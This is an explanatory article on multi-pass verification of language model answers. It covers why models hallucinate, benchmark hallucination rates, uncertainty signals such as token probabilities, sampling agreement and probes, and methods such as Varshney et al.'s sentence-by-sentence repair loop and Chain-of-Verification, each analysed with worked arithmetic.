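# Multi-pass verification of language model answers and its effect on factual accuracy

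## What a verification pass does and how to tell whether it helped

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. In the simplest arrangement, the user gets the model's first answer. In multi-pass verification, the system checks that answer and changes what fails the check before delivering it. Each round of checking and revising is a verification pass, and a system may run one or several. In a cascade, the later, more demanding checks run only on what the earlier ones left uncertain.

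Verification passes are used because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones. These errors are usually called hallucinations, which *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) defines as content that is incorrect, self-contradictory or made up without a reliable basis. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3, an early model, responded to incomplete clinical prompts with fluent, invented prescriptions.

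### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A language model learns both grammar and facts by predicting text, but grammar is far easier to learn this way. English sentence patterns recur millions of times in the training data. The year an obscure astronomer died may appear once or never, and the model can't infer it from other people's dates. It can still produce a well-formed sentence with a plausible year. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat this as a classification problem. They argue that when a model can't tell false statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure in training will lead it to generate some of the false ones.

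They blame the persistence of the problem on how developers grade models. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a fact correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess is worth 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero, so any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and abstaining (saying "I don't know") is better unless the model is more likely right than wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists well-known tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It also describes a bias in training from human ratings, which arises because raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

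The wording of an answer gives a reader little warning that it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models (models anyone can download) 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail removed, and two people scored the replies. Even on the full questions, 39.1% of the attempted answers were wrong. Across both versions, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%). But 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might", so anyone who double-checked only the hedged answers would have missed most of the errors. The models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the error rates probably don't carry over to the strongest systems.

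### How often leading models guess

For those systems the best current figures come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how its test works. The original version had 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software, hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The model gets no web search or other tools, and the instructions tell it to answer only if confident. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

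$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Of the questions the model did not get right, how many did it answer incorrectly instead of declining to answer?

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports the rate as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Its earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

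The share of all answers that are wrong differs from these figures because it also depends on how much the model knows. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. The other approximate figures below come from the same calculation.

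| Model | Correct | Guessing rate when not correct | Wrong, out of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max effort) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Fable guesses far more readily than Carbon but also gets many more questions right. Which is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Neither row shows how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use, where questions are easier and the model can often search the web.

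The rates have fallen, though not steadily. GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 81% in the 2025 paper. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra had a higher rate than its predecessor, at 59%.

### One pass, step by step

Here is a draft about an invented person:

> Inger Valbak (1902–1971) was a Danish astronomer. She grew up in Aarhus and studied in Copenhagen. She discovered two comets, became director of the Skovby observatory in 1938 and wrote a popular book about the Moon.

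Suppose that all of this is true except for two things. Valbak discovered only one comet, and she never ran the observatory.

The system first splits the draft into claims, which are single factual statements it can check one at a time. This draft contains eight: Inger Valbak's nationality and profession, her birth year, her death year, Aarhus, Copenhagen, the comets, the directorship and the book. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "She discovered two comets" becomes "Inger Valbak discovered two comets". If the program leaves out the name, the checker will search for the wrong person.

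Checking takes time and money, so many systems next choose which claims to check. To do this they need an uncertainty signal, which is anything that helps to guess where the answer may be wrong, such as low probabilities on particular words or disagreement between several drafts. Suppose the system has the model write the biography five times, and the death year, the comet count, the directorship and the book vary from draft to draft. The system then checks those four claims and leaves the other four unchecked, so it would miss a wrong home town if the model had written the same one in every draft.

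The verifier, the model or program that decides whether a claim stands, now compares the four claims with some evidence. In this case it has outside evidence, meaning information that the model did not produce itself: a short encyclopedia entry. The entry confirms the death year, credits Valbak with one comet, names someone else as director in 1938, and contains nothing about a book. (Other designs have no outside evidence, and the model simply takes a second look.)

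The system then keeps the death year, replaces "two comets" with "one comet" and deletes the directorship. For the book, it could keep the claim, delete it, or abstain by writing that it found no confirmation. Finally, it rewrites the last sentence so that the remaining parts fit together. Because rewriting is also text generation, it can introduce errors that the draft did not contain. For example, the system might write that Valbak discovered her comet in 1938, using the date left over from the deleted clause.

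Some systems also keep a revision record, a log that links each change to the claim checked, the evidence used and the decision made. In the comet example, the record would contain the old claim, the line from the encyclopedia and the decision to replace the claim. An ordinary comparison of the two versions would show that "two" became "one", but not why.

The system then either stops or runs another pass. It might stop after a fixed number of passes, or when a pass changes nothing. A second pass could catch the misplaced 1938, but only if it splits the revised text into claims again instead of reusing the old list.

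### True, or only supported

The claim about the Moon book is hard to classify because it is true but the encyclopedia does not support it. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) use "intrinsic hallucination" for output that contradicts a source and "extrinsic hallucination" for output that adds something the source does not contain. They point out that the added material can be accurate. In their example, an answer correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds a completion date for the manuscript that may well be right but is not in the reference text.

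A verifier that works from a given source can only establish whether the source supports a claim. It will pass a false claim that repeats a misprint in the source and fail a true claim that the source omits. Support is the right standard for a summary of a contract, since the reader wants to know what the contract says. For a question about the world, support is a proxy for truth, and its reliability depends on how much the source covers. A system that treats "not in the source" as "false" will delete true claims from the answer.

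### What deletion does to the score

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true (or supported, if that is the standard). Factual recall is the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. Suppose a good short biography of Valbak would contain ten facts. The draft touches on seven of them, counting her single comet, and leaves out three.

| Version | Claims | True claims | Precision | Recall |
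| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | 8 | 6 | 75% | 60% |
| Delete every claim the entry does not support | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| Correct the comets, delete the directorship, keep the book | 7 | 7 | 100% | 70% |
| "Inger Valbak was a Danish astronomer." | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10% |

The last three versions have the same precision, even though one of them contains almost no information. If an experiment reports a rise in precision but doesn't measure what was left out, readers can't tell whether the answers got better or only shorter.

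Precision also depends on how finely the program splits the text. If it counts "Danish" and "astronomer" as separate claims, the draft's precision rises from 6/8 to 7/9, or 78%, even though the text is the same. The weakness of recall is that somebody must decide what belongs on the list of ten.

Whole answers raise the same problem when a system can abstain, because a model can lower its error rate among attempted answers by refusing every difficult question. Sadi and colleagues therefore report that rate together with coverage, the share of questions the model attempts. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero on their 2025 index and placed fourth out of 36, even though the index penalizes guessing.

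### Fixing and breaking

For questions with one right answer, two numbers describe what a pass does. The fix rate $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it makes right. The break rate $b$ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a share $p$ of the answers was right beforehand, then $p(1-b)$ were right and stay right, $(1-p)f$ were wrong and become right, and the new accuracy is

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)f$$

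Subtract $p$ and the change is $(1-p)f - pb$. This is positive only when

$$p < \frac{f}{f+b}$$

A verification pass that fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones raises accuracy only if fewer than about 86% of the answers (0.30/0.35) were right to begin with. If 600 of 1,000 answers are right, the pass fixes 120 and breaks 30, and accuracy rises from 60% to 69%. If 950 are right, the same pass fixes 15 and breaks about 48, and accuracy falls from 95% to about 92%, because it has more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to fix.

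So a pass that helped a weak model can harm a strong one. If a model is already 95% accurate, a pass that fixes 30% of its wrong answers must break fewer than about 1.6% of its right ones to improve accuracy overall. Current models are close enough to the break-even point for this to matter. In the test above, Fable 5.2 was right on roughly 87% of the questions it attempted, leaving aside partly correct answers, even though the questions were chosen for their difficulty. That is slightly above the accuracy at which the hypothetical pass starts to do more harm than good.

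The formula does not predict how a given verifier will do on a new model, because $f$ and $b$ vary from model to model. The errors a strong model still makes are presumably the harder ones, so $f$ probably falls as $p$ rises. The formula also does not account for abstention. Replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" removes an error without raising accuracy, while replacing a right answer lowers accuracy without adding an error.

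Selective checking is appealing because the effect of a verification pass depends on how accurate the checked answers already are. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, but an uncertainty signal can pick out a group of its answers that are right only 60% of the time. An imperfect verifier can improve accuracy on that group while leaving the other answers unchanged.

### Compared with what, at what cost, judged by whom

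Comparing the revised answer with the draft can overstate the benefit of verification. Suppose a model drafts from memory and then verifies with a web search. The revised answer will probably be better, but the improvement may come entirely from the search, so a fair comparison is with the same model searching before it writes. The comparison should also match computing effort. If verification triples the amount of text the model generates, the model without verification should also generate three times as much text to produce its first answer, perhaps by reasoning for longer or by taking a vote among several attempts. Any gain should then be weighed against the added expense, the delay and the true claims that the pass removed.

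Measured accuracy also depends on the judge, the person or model that scores the final answers in an experiment. Jackson and colleagues sensibly picked the grading model that agreed best with human graders among those they tried, but human graders make mistakes too. The two raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues agreed on 92.5% of the correctness labels they both assigned, yet both had been marking requests for clarification as wrong answers. An audit before the analysis changed 247 labels. There is more reason for care when a developer grades its own product. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI was still changing Astra's evaluation figures after the model's launch.

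The worst arrangement is for the judge to share the verifier's blind spots, because they are the same model or use the same source. If the judge is given the encyclopedia entry that the verifier used, it will count the deletion of Valbak's book as an improvement.

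## Checking only the words the model was unsure of

A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities are the uncertainty signal that takes the least extra computation, because the model produces them anyway. If the chosen token had a low probability, most of the probability was on other tokens, which may be a reason to check it. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and unusually complete system based on this idea.

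### One sentence at a time

The model writes one sentence at a time, and the system checks each sentence and repairs it if necessary before the model writes the next. In one example, the model starts an article on the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler by correctly giving his birth year as 1953 but wrongly giving his birthplace as Jupiter, Florida. The pass then runs as follows.

1. The system asks the model to list the key phrases in its sentence, such as "pitcher", "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida".
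2. It scores each phrase by its least probable token and keeps the low-scoring phrases for checking.
3. For each of these the model writes a yes/no question, such as whether Mahler was born in Jupiter, Florida.
4. The system searches the web with that question, and the model answers it from the search results.
5. If the answer is no, the model rewrites the sentence from the same results (Mahler was born in Austin, Texas). The new sentence replaces the old one in the prompt, and the model continues from there.

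One model does all the writing and judging, and only the search brings in outside evidence. The system checks the least probable phrase first and moves on to repair as soon as one phrase fails, so it may never check the others in that sentence.

### Why the least probable token

Most names and dates span several tokens, so the system has to combine several probabilities into one score. Varshney and colleagues compared the average, the normalized product (the geometric mean) and the minimum, and chose the minimum. They explain why with the name of the US president. A model that is unsure who the president is may give "Joe" a low probability, but once it has written "Joe", the token "Biden" is almost certain to follow. If the two probabilities are 0.30 and 0.98, the average is 0.64 and the geometric mean is 0.54, both of which look fairly confident. The minimum is 0.30, the probability of the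 token where the model was choosing whom to name.

The minimum picked out errors in GPT-3.5's own phrases better than the other two scores did, but the signal was weak. False phrases scored only about 0.15 lower than true ones on average. Ranking whole sentences by their least probable key token gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.62, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, averaged over all thresholds. A random ranking would have scored about 0.47, because 47% of the sentences were wrong. Taking the minimum over every word in the sentence gave 0.57, presumably because a word like "eventually" can be improbable for reasons of style even when the sentence is true.

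### What the system achieved with GPT-3.5

The main experiment used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, to write articles on 150 topics in sports, music, politics and other fields. The researchers drew the topics from long Wikipedia articles to avoid obscure ones. They labeled the first five sentences of each generated article themselves, using web searches. They counted a sentence as wrong in the few cases where they found no evidence either way.

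They first tested detection alone, checking every key phrase regardless of the model's confidence. The often-quoted recall of about 88% therefore measures the question-and-search step, not whether token probabilities find the right phrases to check. They also tried "self-inquiry", in which the model answers the question from memory.

| How the model answers the check question | False phrases caught | True phrases wrongly flagged | Wrong sentences caught | Right sentences wrongly flagged |
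| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With web search results | 88% | 32% | 86% | 48% |
| From memory | 46% | 25% | 64% | 39% |

The check missed more than half of the false phrases when it had no outside evidence. With search, it caught most of them but also flagged nearly half of the correct sentences, because one failed phrase is enough to flag a whole sentence.

The many false alarms did little harm because the repair step rarely damaged correct sentences. Repair corrected 57.6% of the wrong sentences that the check flagged and made about 3% of the flagged correct sentences wrong, so the abstract's claim that it introduced no new errors is slightly overstated. The whole pass had a fix rate of about 0.50 and a break rate of about 0.015. By the formula in the previous section, if both rates stayed the same, such a pass would help as long as fewer than about 97% of the sentences were right to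 begin with.

Many of the failed repairs fixed only some of the errors. The model wrote that the motorcycle racer Freddie Frith was born in London in 1929 and began racing in 1951. The repair corrected his birthplace to Grimsby and his birth year to 1909, but it gave the start of his career as 1935, when the correct year was 1930. The researchers still counted the sentence as wrong, which was strict but fair. In another case, the model had named "Harry S. Kennedy" as the 35th US president, and the repair produced a true sentence about John F. Kennedy. The researchers counted this as a failure too, although a judge who checked only whether the sentence was true would have passed it.

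With the complete loop, the share of wrong sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. In a smaller test on 50 sentences with the open model Vicuna-13B, it fell from 56% to 18%.

### The part that repair does not explain

Detection and repair together cannot account for a drop in the error rate from 47.5% to 14.5%. Out of 1,000 sentences, 475 would start out wrong. The check flags 86% of those, or about 408, and repair fixes 57.6% of the flagged ones, or 235, which leaves 240 wrong. The pass also breaks about 8 of the 525 correct sentences, so the final error rate should be near 25%. Even this estimate is low, because it assumes that the system checks every phrase, while the full loop checks only the uncertain ones.

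Varshney and colleagues attribute the rest to preventing later errors. A model conditions each sentence on what it has already written, so one false sentence can lead to others. In their data, a sentence was more often wrong when an earlier one had been wrong, and the gap grew as the article went on. In one of their examples, the model described William J. Flanagan Jr., a retired US Navy admiral, as the founder of a financial firm in New York. If that sentence stays in the prompt, the next ones will probably be about finance.

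To close the gap by itself, prevention would have to reduce the error rate of sentences drafted inside the loop, before repair, from 47.5% to about 27%. That is a large reduction, and the first sentence of each article can't benefit from it.

The correlation between earlier and later errors is also weak evidence that repairing early errors prevents later ones. A model that knows little about a musician will tend to get both the second and the fourth sentence wrong, even if neither error causes the other. The obvious test is to run the same checks after the article is finished and compare the results. Varshney and colleagues argue that checking afterward would work less well, but they report no experiment that isolates the effect of repairing early.

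The search results may also have contributed, since the design allows them to stay in the prompt while the model writes the next sentence. This would help even if no sentence needed repair. The detection and repair figures may not be directly combinable, because about 71% of the flagged sentences were wrong in the repair experiment, against 62% in the detection experiment.

The article experiment doesn't compare the loop with a model that searches before it writes. A smaller experiment does, on 50 questions that each require linking two facts. GPT-3.5 alone got 54% of them wrong, and 50% when the prompt included worked examples. It got 38% wrong with search results for the question in the prompt, and 26% with the full loop. So one search at the start was enough for more than half of the loop's improvement over GPT-3.5 alone. The full loop got six fewer questions wrong than the single search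 did, but it could run several searches per question.

### Whether errors sit where the model is unsure

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) test the premise most directly in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had open models write long, detailed answers, and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each name, date, citation or similar item as supported or not. They then scored each item by its most uncertain token, as Varshney and colleagues did.

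With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of supported items, Llama-3.3-70B's token probabilities caught 30% of unsupported ones. Suppose an answer set contains 1,000 names, 200 of them false. At those rates, 60 false names and 80 true ones would go to the verifier, so even a perfect verifier would miss the other 140 false names. A looser threshold catches more false names but also sends more true ones to the verifier, so the method skips fewer checks.

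The same signal does much better on short trivia answers, where it caught 50% of the errors for the 70B model and 75% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the earlier research used short answers, which may be why the premise seems more reliable than it is.

The labels were noisy. A person who rechecked 50 items agreed with 84% of the labels, and in a separate test the labeling system missed about a fifth of the errors researchers had planted. But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because probes did far better on the same labels. A probe is a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token) instead of its output probabilities. A simple probe caught 65% of the unsupported items at the same false-alarm rate, and a version that also trained small additions to the network caught 72%. The network's internal state evidently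 contains information about errors that the token probabilities don't show.

Low token probabilities also flag many true statements. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, divided 157 biographies by GPT-3.5 into 18,785 short units and labeled 15% of them false. At its best threshold, a score based on token likelihood caught 74% of the false units, but only 18% of the units it flagged were false, compared with 15% if every unit had been flagged. The best of the five scores they tested, Focus, concentrates on names and other keywords and takes into account uncertainty about earlier words. It caught 66% of the false units, and 38% of the units it flagged were false.

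The journal version, *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), gives one reason why correct names look doubtful. One biography says that the actress Taral Hicks appeared in films such as *A Bronx Tale*, *Just Cause* and *Belly*. The model could have listed the films in any order, so after "films such as" the probability is split among several correct titles. A low probability can therefore mean either that the model had many good ways to continue or that it didn't know the answer, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

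A word's position in the sentence also makes the model's confidence misleading. In these biographies, 9% of the first six words in a sentence were false, against 36% of the last six. But the models were least confident at the start of a sentence and grew more confident as it went on, so their confidence was lowest where errors were less common.

The study is a harsh test for two reasons. Other models scored text that GPT-3.5 had written, so their probabilities do not measure GPT-3.5's own uncertainty. The scores are also averages over each unit's tokens, and the "Joe Biden" example shows the problem with averaging. The experiment by Obeso and colleagues avoids both problems, but its result for long answers is still poor.

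### What happens to a confident error

Varshney and colleagues' method doesn't check a false phrase if the model gave its tokens high probabilities. The error remains unless another phrase in the same sentence fails its check and the rewrite happens to correct both. If it remains, the sentence goes into the prompt uncorrected and leads to more errors, provided Varshney and colleagues are right about how errors spread.

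If the signal selects 30% of the false claims, the verifier catches 88% of those, and repair succeeds on 58% of the ones caught, the pass corrects about 15% of all the false claims. These rates come from different models and count different things, so 15% is only a rough estimate. Still, a better verifier helps little when most of the false claims never reach it.

Sampling consistency, the signal in the Valbak example, takes more computation. The system counts how many of the sampled answers support each claim, on the assumption that invented details vary between answers more than facts learned in training. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) compared this method with token scores on 50 biographies and 50 other topics. Each figure below, averaged over several models, is the chance that the method ranks a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one. Guessing would give 0.50.

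| Uncertainty signal | Biographies | Other topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity (based on the average log-probability of the claim's tokens) | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Entropy at the claim's most uncertain token | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Agreement combined with separate questions (IUQ) | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Agreement was clearly the better signal, but comparing the claims with the samples took about 136,000 tokens per topic, while a single answer took 262.

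Checking for agreement also fails when the samples share a mistake. Fan and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B five times for a biography of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Three of the five answers made him an Irish architect. In the one they analyzed, the model added a firm, a tower and two awards, and all 11 claims were false. The firm and the tower appeared in no other sample, so checking for agreement would expose them. But 60% of the samples supported the claim that Byrne is an architect, on which all the other claims depend.

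The cause is the same conditioning on earlier text that Varshney and colleagues described. Once an answer starts with "Irish architect", the rest stays consistent with it, and several samples can start with the same wrong guess. Fan and colleagues therefore turn each claim into a short question and put it to the model without the biography. When they asked for Byrne's profession this way, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. None of these was the expected answer, but the disagreement showed that the model had no reliable answer. Under their IUQ score, a claim counts as less reliable when the separate answers contradict it, and so do the claims that come after it. The gain over plain agreement was only two or three points. Neither method can detect a false answer that the model gives in every sample and to every question.

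### Reading the probabilities as a sequence

Token probabilities may carry more information than their minimum or average captures. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) argue in *HALT* that the way uncertainty rises and falls through an answer is informative, and that summaries such as the minimum used by Varshney and colleagues discard this information. The HALT detector is a small neural network that reads the logarithms of the 20 highest probabilities for each token in order, then gives a single verdict on the whole response.

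On responses from existing datasets, covering both factual and reasoning errors, the detector scored 0.67 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing faulty and sound responses. The best classifier trained only on summary statistics scored 0.43, and weighted random guessing scored about 0.51. So the order of the probabilities matters, though the detector is still far from reliable.

The result is weaker evidence about the minimum than it seems, because Shapiro and colleagues' baseline summary scores are mainly averages. Most of their tests also used responses that another model had written. When the detector scored responses that Llama-3.1-8B had written itself, it beat a sampling method on one reading-comprehension dataset (0.90 against 0.65, on the same scale as the table above) but did much worse on another (0.65 against 0.91).

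A sentence-by-sentence system still needs phrase scores, because a verdict on the whole response doesn't identify which name to look up. Each model also needs its own detector. The score of the detector trained on Llama's probabilities fell from 0.67 to 0.54 when it was applied to those of Qwen, another open model.

### Regenerating only the flagged answers

A system can still use a whole-answer signal to decide which answers the model should attempt again. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) tested this without outside evidence, using a probe called CLAP that reads activations from every layer of the network. If CLAP flags the first answer, the model produces another with DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the predictions of the network's final layer with those of its middle layers. If CLAP flags the second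 answer too, the system abstains.

Suresh and colleagues tested three 7-billion-parameter models on trivia and on yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning. They report accuracy among the questions each model attempted. Recalculating their averages as shares of all questions makes the trade-offs easier to see.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the first answer | 42% | 58% | 0% |
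| Always use the DoLa answer | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Use the DoLa answer only if CLAP flags the first | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Abstain if CLAP flags the first answer | 33% | 15% | 52% |
| Use the DoLa answer if CLAP flags the first, abstain if it flags both | 48% | 25% | 27% |

Regenerating only the flagged answers worked better than regenerating all of them, because DoLa makes many right answers wrong. Adding abstention then cut wrong answers by 21 points and right answers by about 6. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use, but the strategy in the last row gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than keeping the first answer.

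The pass helped on average, but it did not help Llama-7B on trivia questions. Llama-7B answered 57.3% of them correctly at first. Always using DoLa cut that to 48.6%, and using it only on flagged answers gave 56.3%, still slightly below the original score. Vicuna-7B rose from 14.6% to 31.0% on the same kind of question. The break-even formula would suggest this difference, since Llama-7B had more right answers to lose. How CLAP would do on much larger models is unknown.

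Obeso and colleagues found a harsher trade-off when they used their own probe to stop doubtful answers on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. They estimate that cutting errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they call the method impractical in its current form.

### When the token probabilities are not available

Probes need access to the network itself, so people who use a closed model through its provider's interface can't use them. Token probabilities are easier to get but not always available. Shapiro and colleagues write that most current interfaces return the top candidate tokens with their probabilities, but Fan and colleagues had no token scores for GPT-4o and left those results blank.

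As a fallback, Varshney and colleagues suggest checking every key phrase or choosing phrases by some rule of thumb. Checking every phrase avoids skipping errors that the model was confident about. But with a little over three key phrases per sentence, it takes eight or nine model calls and about three searches for each sentence, before any repair. The biographies that Yeh and colleagues labeled suggest some rules that need fewer checks, such as starting with numbers (36% were false) and concentrating on the ends of sentences. Those rates describe GPT-3.5, though, and a newer model may make errors in other places.

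Sampling needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any model. For GPT-4o, agreement among five samples scored 0.73 on biographies and 0.71 on other topics, somewhat below the averages across all models.

A second, open model can also read the closed model's answer. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on one open model and applied them to text from other models, and the probes' scores usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 on the 0.5-to-1 scale used above. The probes did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones, probably because a large model gets some facts right that a small one hasn't learned. This is a drawback here because the closed model is usually the larger of the two.

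## Answering check questions without seeing the draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduces Chain-of-Verification, or CoVe, a four-step method that uses a single model throughout. It doesn't require token probabilities or outside evidence, so it works with any model that can follow instructions or imitate a few examples.

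1. It drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the answers.

In the paper's main example, a user asks ChatGPT for politicians born in New York, and the draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others. ChatGPT then answers check questions about where each of them was born, correctly giving Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. The final list keeps Trump and drops the other two. The draft had therefore wrongly included two people whose birthplaces ChatGPT could state correctly when asked directly.

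### How much of the draft the model can see

A language model tends to repeat what is already in its prompt. If the prompt contains a list that wrongly gives New York as Bloomberg's birthplace, the model is more likely to answer "New York" when asked where he was born, which would confirm the error. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore compared four ways of answering the check questions.

| Variant | Draft visible while answering | Other check questions visible | Separate comparison with the draft |
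| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | yes | yes | no |
| Two-step | no | yes | no |
| Factored | no | no | no |
| Factor+revise | no | no | yes |

In the joint variant, the model writes the check questions and answers them in a single prompt that also contains the draft. In the two-step variant, it answers the questions in a new prompt without the draft, and in the factored variant, it answers each question in a separate prompt. Factor+revise adds another prompt per question, in which the model compares the answer with the original claim and labels the claim consistent, partly consistent or inconsistent. With 16 check questions, this takes about 35 prompts, compared with one for an ordinary answer.

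The model needs to see the draft again to rewrite it. The biography prompts describe the check answers as coming "from another source", although the model wrote them itself. This wording presumably encourages the model to treat the answers as independent evidence.

Hiding the draft doesn't help if the check question is about a different fact from the one in the draft, and the paper contains an unintended example. A draft includes the claim that the Mexican-American War followed the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The check question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, the model answers 1836, and the comparison step is meant to report an inconsistency. Both dates are right, because secession and annexation were different events, so a pass that worked as described would flag a true claim.

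### What the pass removed and what it corrected

The experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from 2023 that had not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompts included examples of each step. The first test had 56 questions, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", and used Wikidata, a public database, as the answer key. Precision rose from 0.17 to 0.29 with the joint variant, 0.32 with the factored variant and 0.36 with the two-step variant.

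Converted to counts, these results are about 198 names in the drafts across the 56 questions, 33 of them right, and about 59 names after the two-step pass, 21 of them right. The number of wrong names fell by 77%. The number of right names fell by 36%, a loss that Dhuliawala and colleagues call "relatively small". The average answer shrank from three or four names to one.

On balance, the pass worked as a filter. Wikidata typically held about 600 correct answers to each question, so it would have been easy to replace wrong names with right ones, but the number of right names fell. On a harder list task, built from Wikipedia categories such as Mexican animated horror films, the factored variant raised precision from 0.12 to 0.22. The published counts for that task don't match the published precision, so they can't show how much the pass removed.

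The second kind of test gives the best evidence of correction. The model answered 418 questions without any documents to consult. Each question asked for several short answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. The factored variant raised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0.39 to 0.48. Precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46.

For every 100 expected answers, the draft supplied roughly 38 right and 57 wrong ones, and the revision supplied about 46 right and 46 wrong. Deleting answers can't raise recall, so the revision must have corrected some wrong answers or filled in missing ones. The form of the question may explain the difference from the list task. If a question asks for an inventor and a year, removing a year that fails its check leaves an obvious gap, while a list of "some politicians" can just get shorter.

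Dhuliawala and colleagues scored biographies with FActScore, a program that uses a language model to check each fact against retrieved passages. The score measures factual precision, the percentage of facts that the model judges to be supported. Multiplying the average score by the average number of facts gives the approximate number of supported facts per biography.

| Version | Score | Facts | Supported | Unsupported |
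| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor+revise removed about half of the unsupported facts and lost one supported fact in twenty. Much of this selectivity came from the separate comparison step, since the factored variant without it lost nearly two supported facts per biography. The pass again mostly removed material, though far more selectively than in the list task. We can't tell from the totals whether it also corrected a few wrong facts while losing a few right ones, and the study had no control that just deleted doubtful facts.

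FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, so "unsupported" doesn't always mean false. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked biographies from several newer methods against both Wikipedia and the web. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and changing the source moved two methods from below the unmodified model to above it. Some of the claims that CoVe removed may therefore have been true.

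With CoVe, Llama scored 71.4, ahead of ChatGPT (58.7) and the search-based service Perplexity (61.6). Dhuliawala and colleagues present this as a notable success. But Llama's biographies contained fewer than 9 supported facts each, compared with about 20 for ChatGPT's and about 25 for Perplexity's. To test whether length explained the scores, the researchers cut another model's biographies to ten sentences, and its score rose only from 41.3 to 42.7. This is good evidence that shortening a text doesn't by itself raise its precision. A reader would still learn more from the longer biographies, but would also encounter more errors.

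### Why a single question is easier than a list

Dhuliawala and colleagues explain the gains by noting that, in the first list task, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. The two rates measure different abilities. Listing politicians born in Boston requires the model to search its memory for people who meet two conditions, while saying where one politician was born requires only a single fact that biographies usually state near the top.

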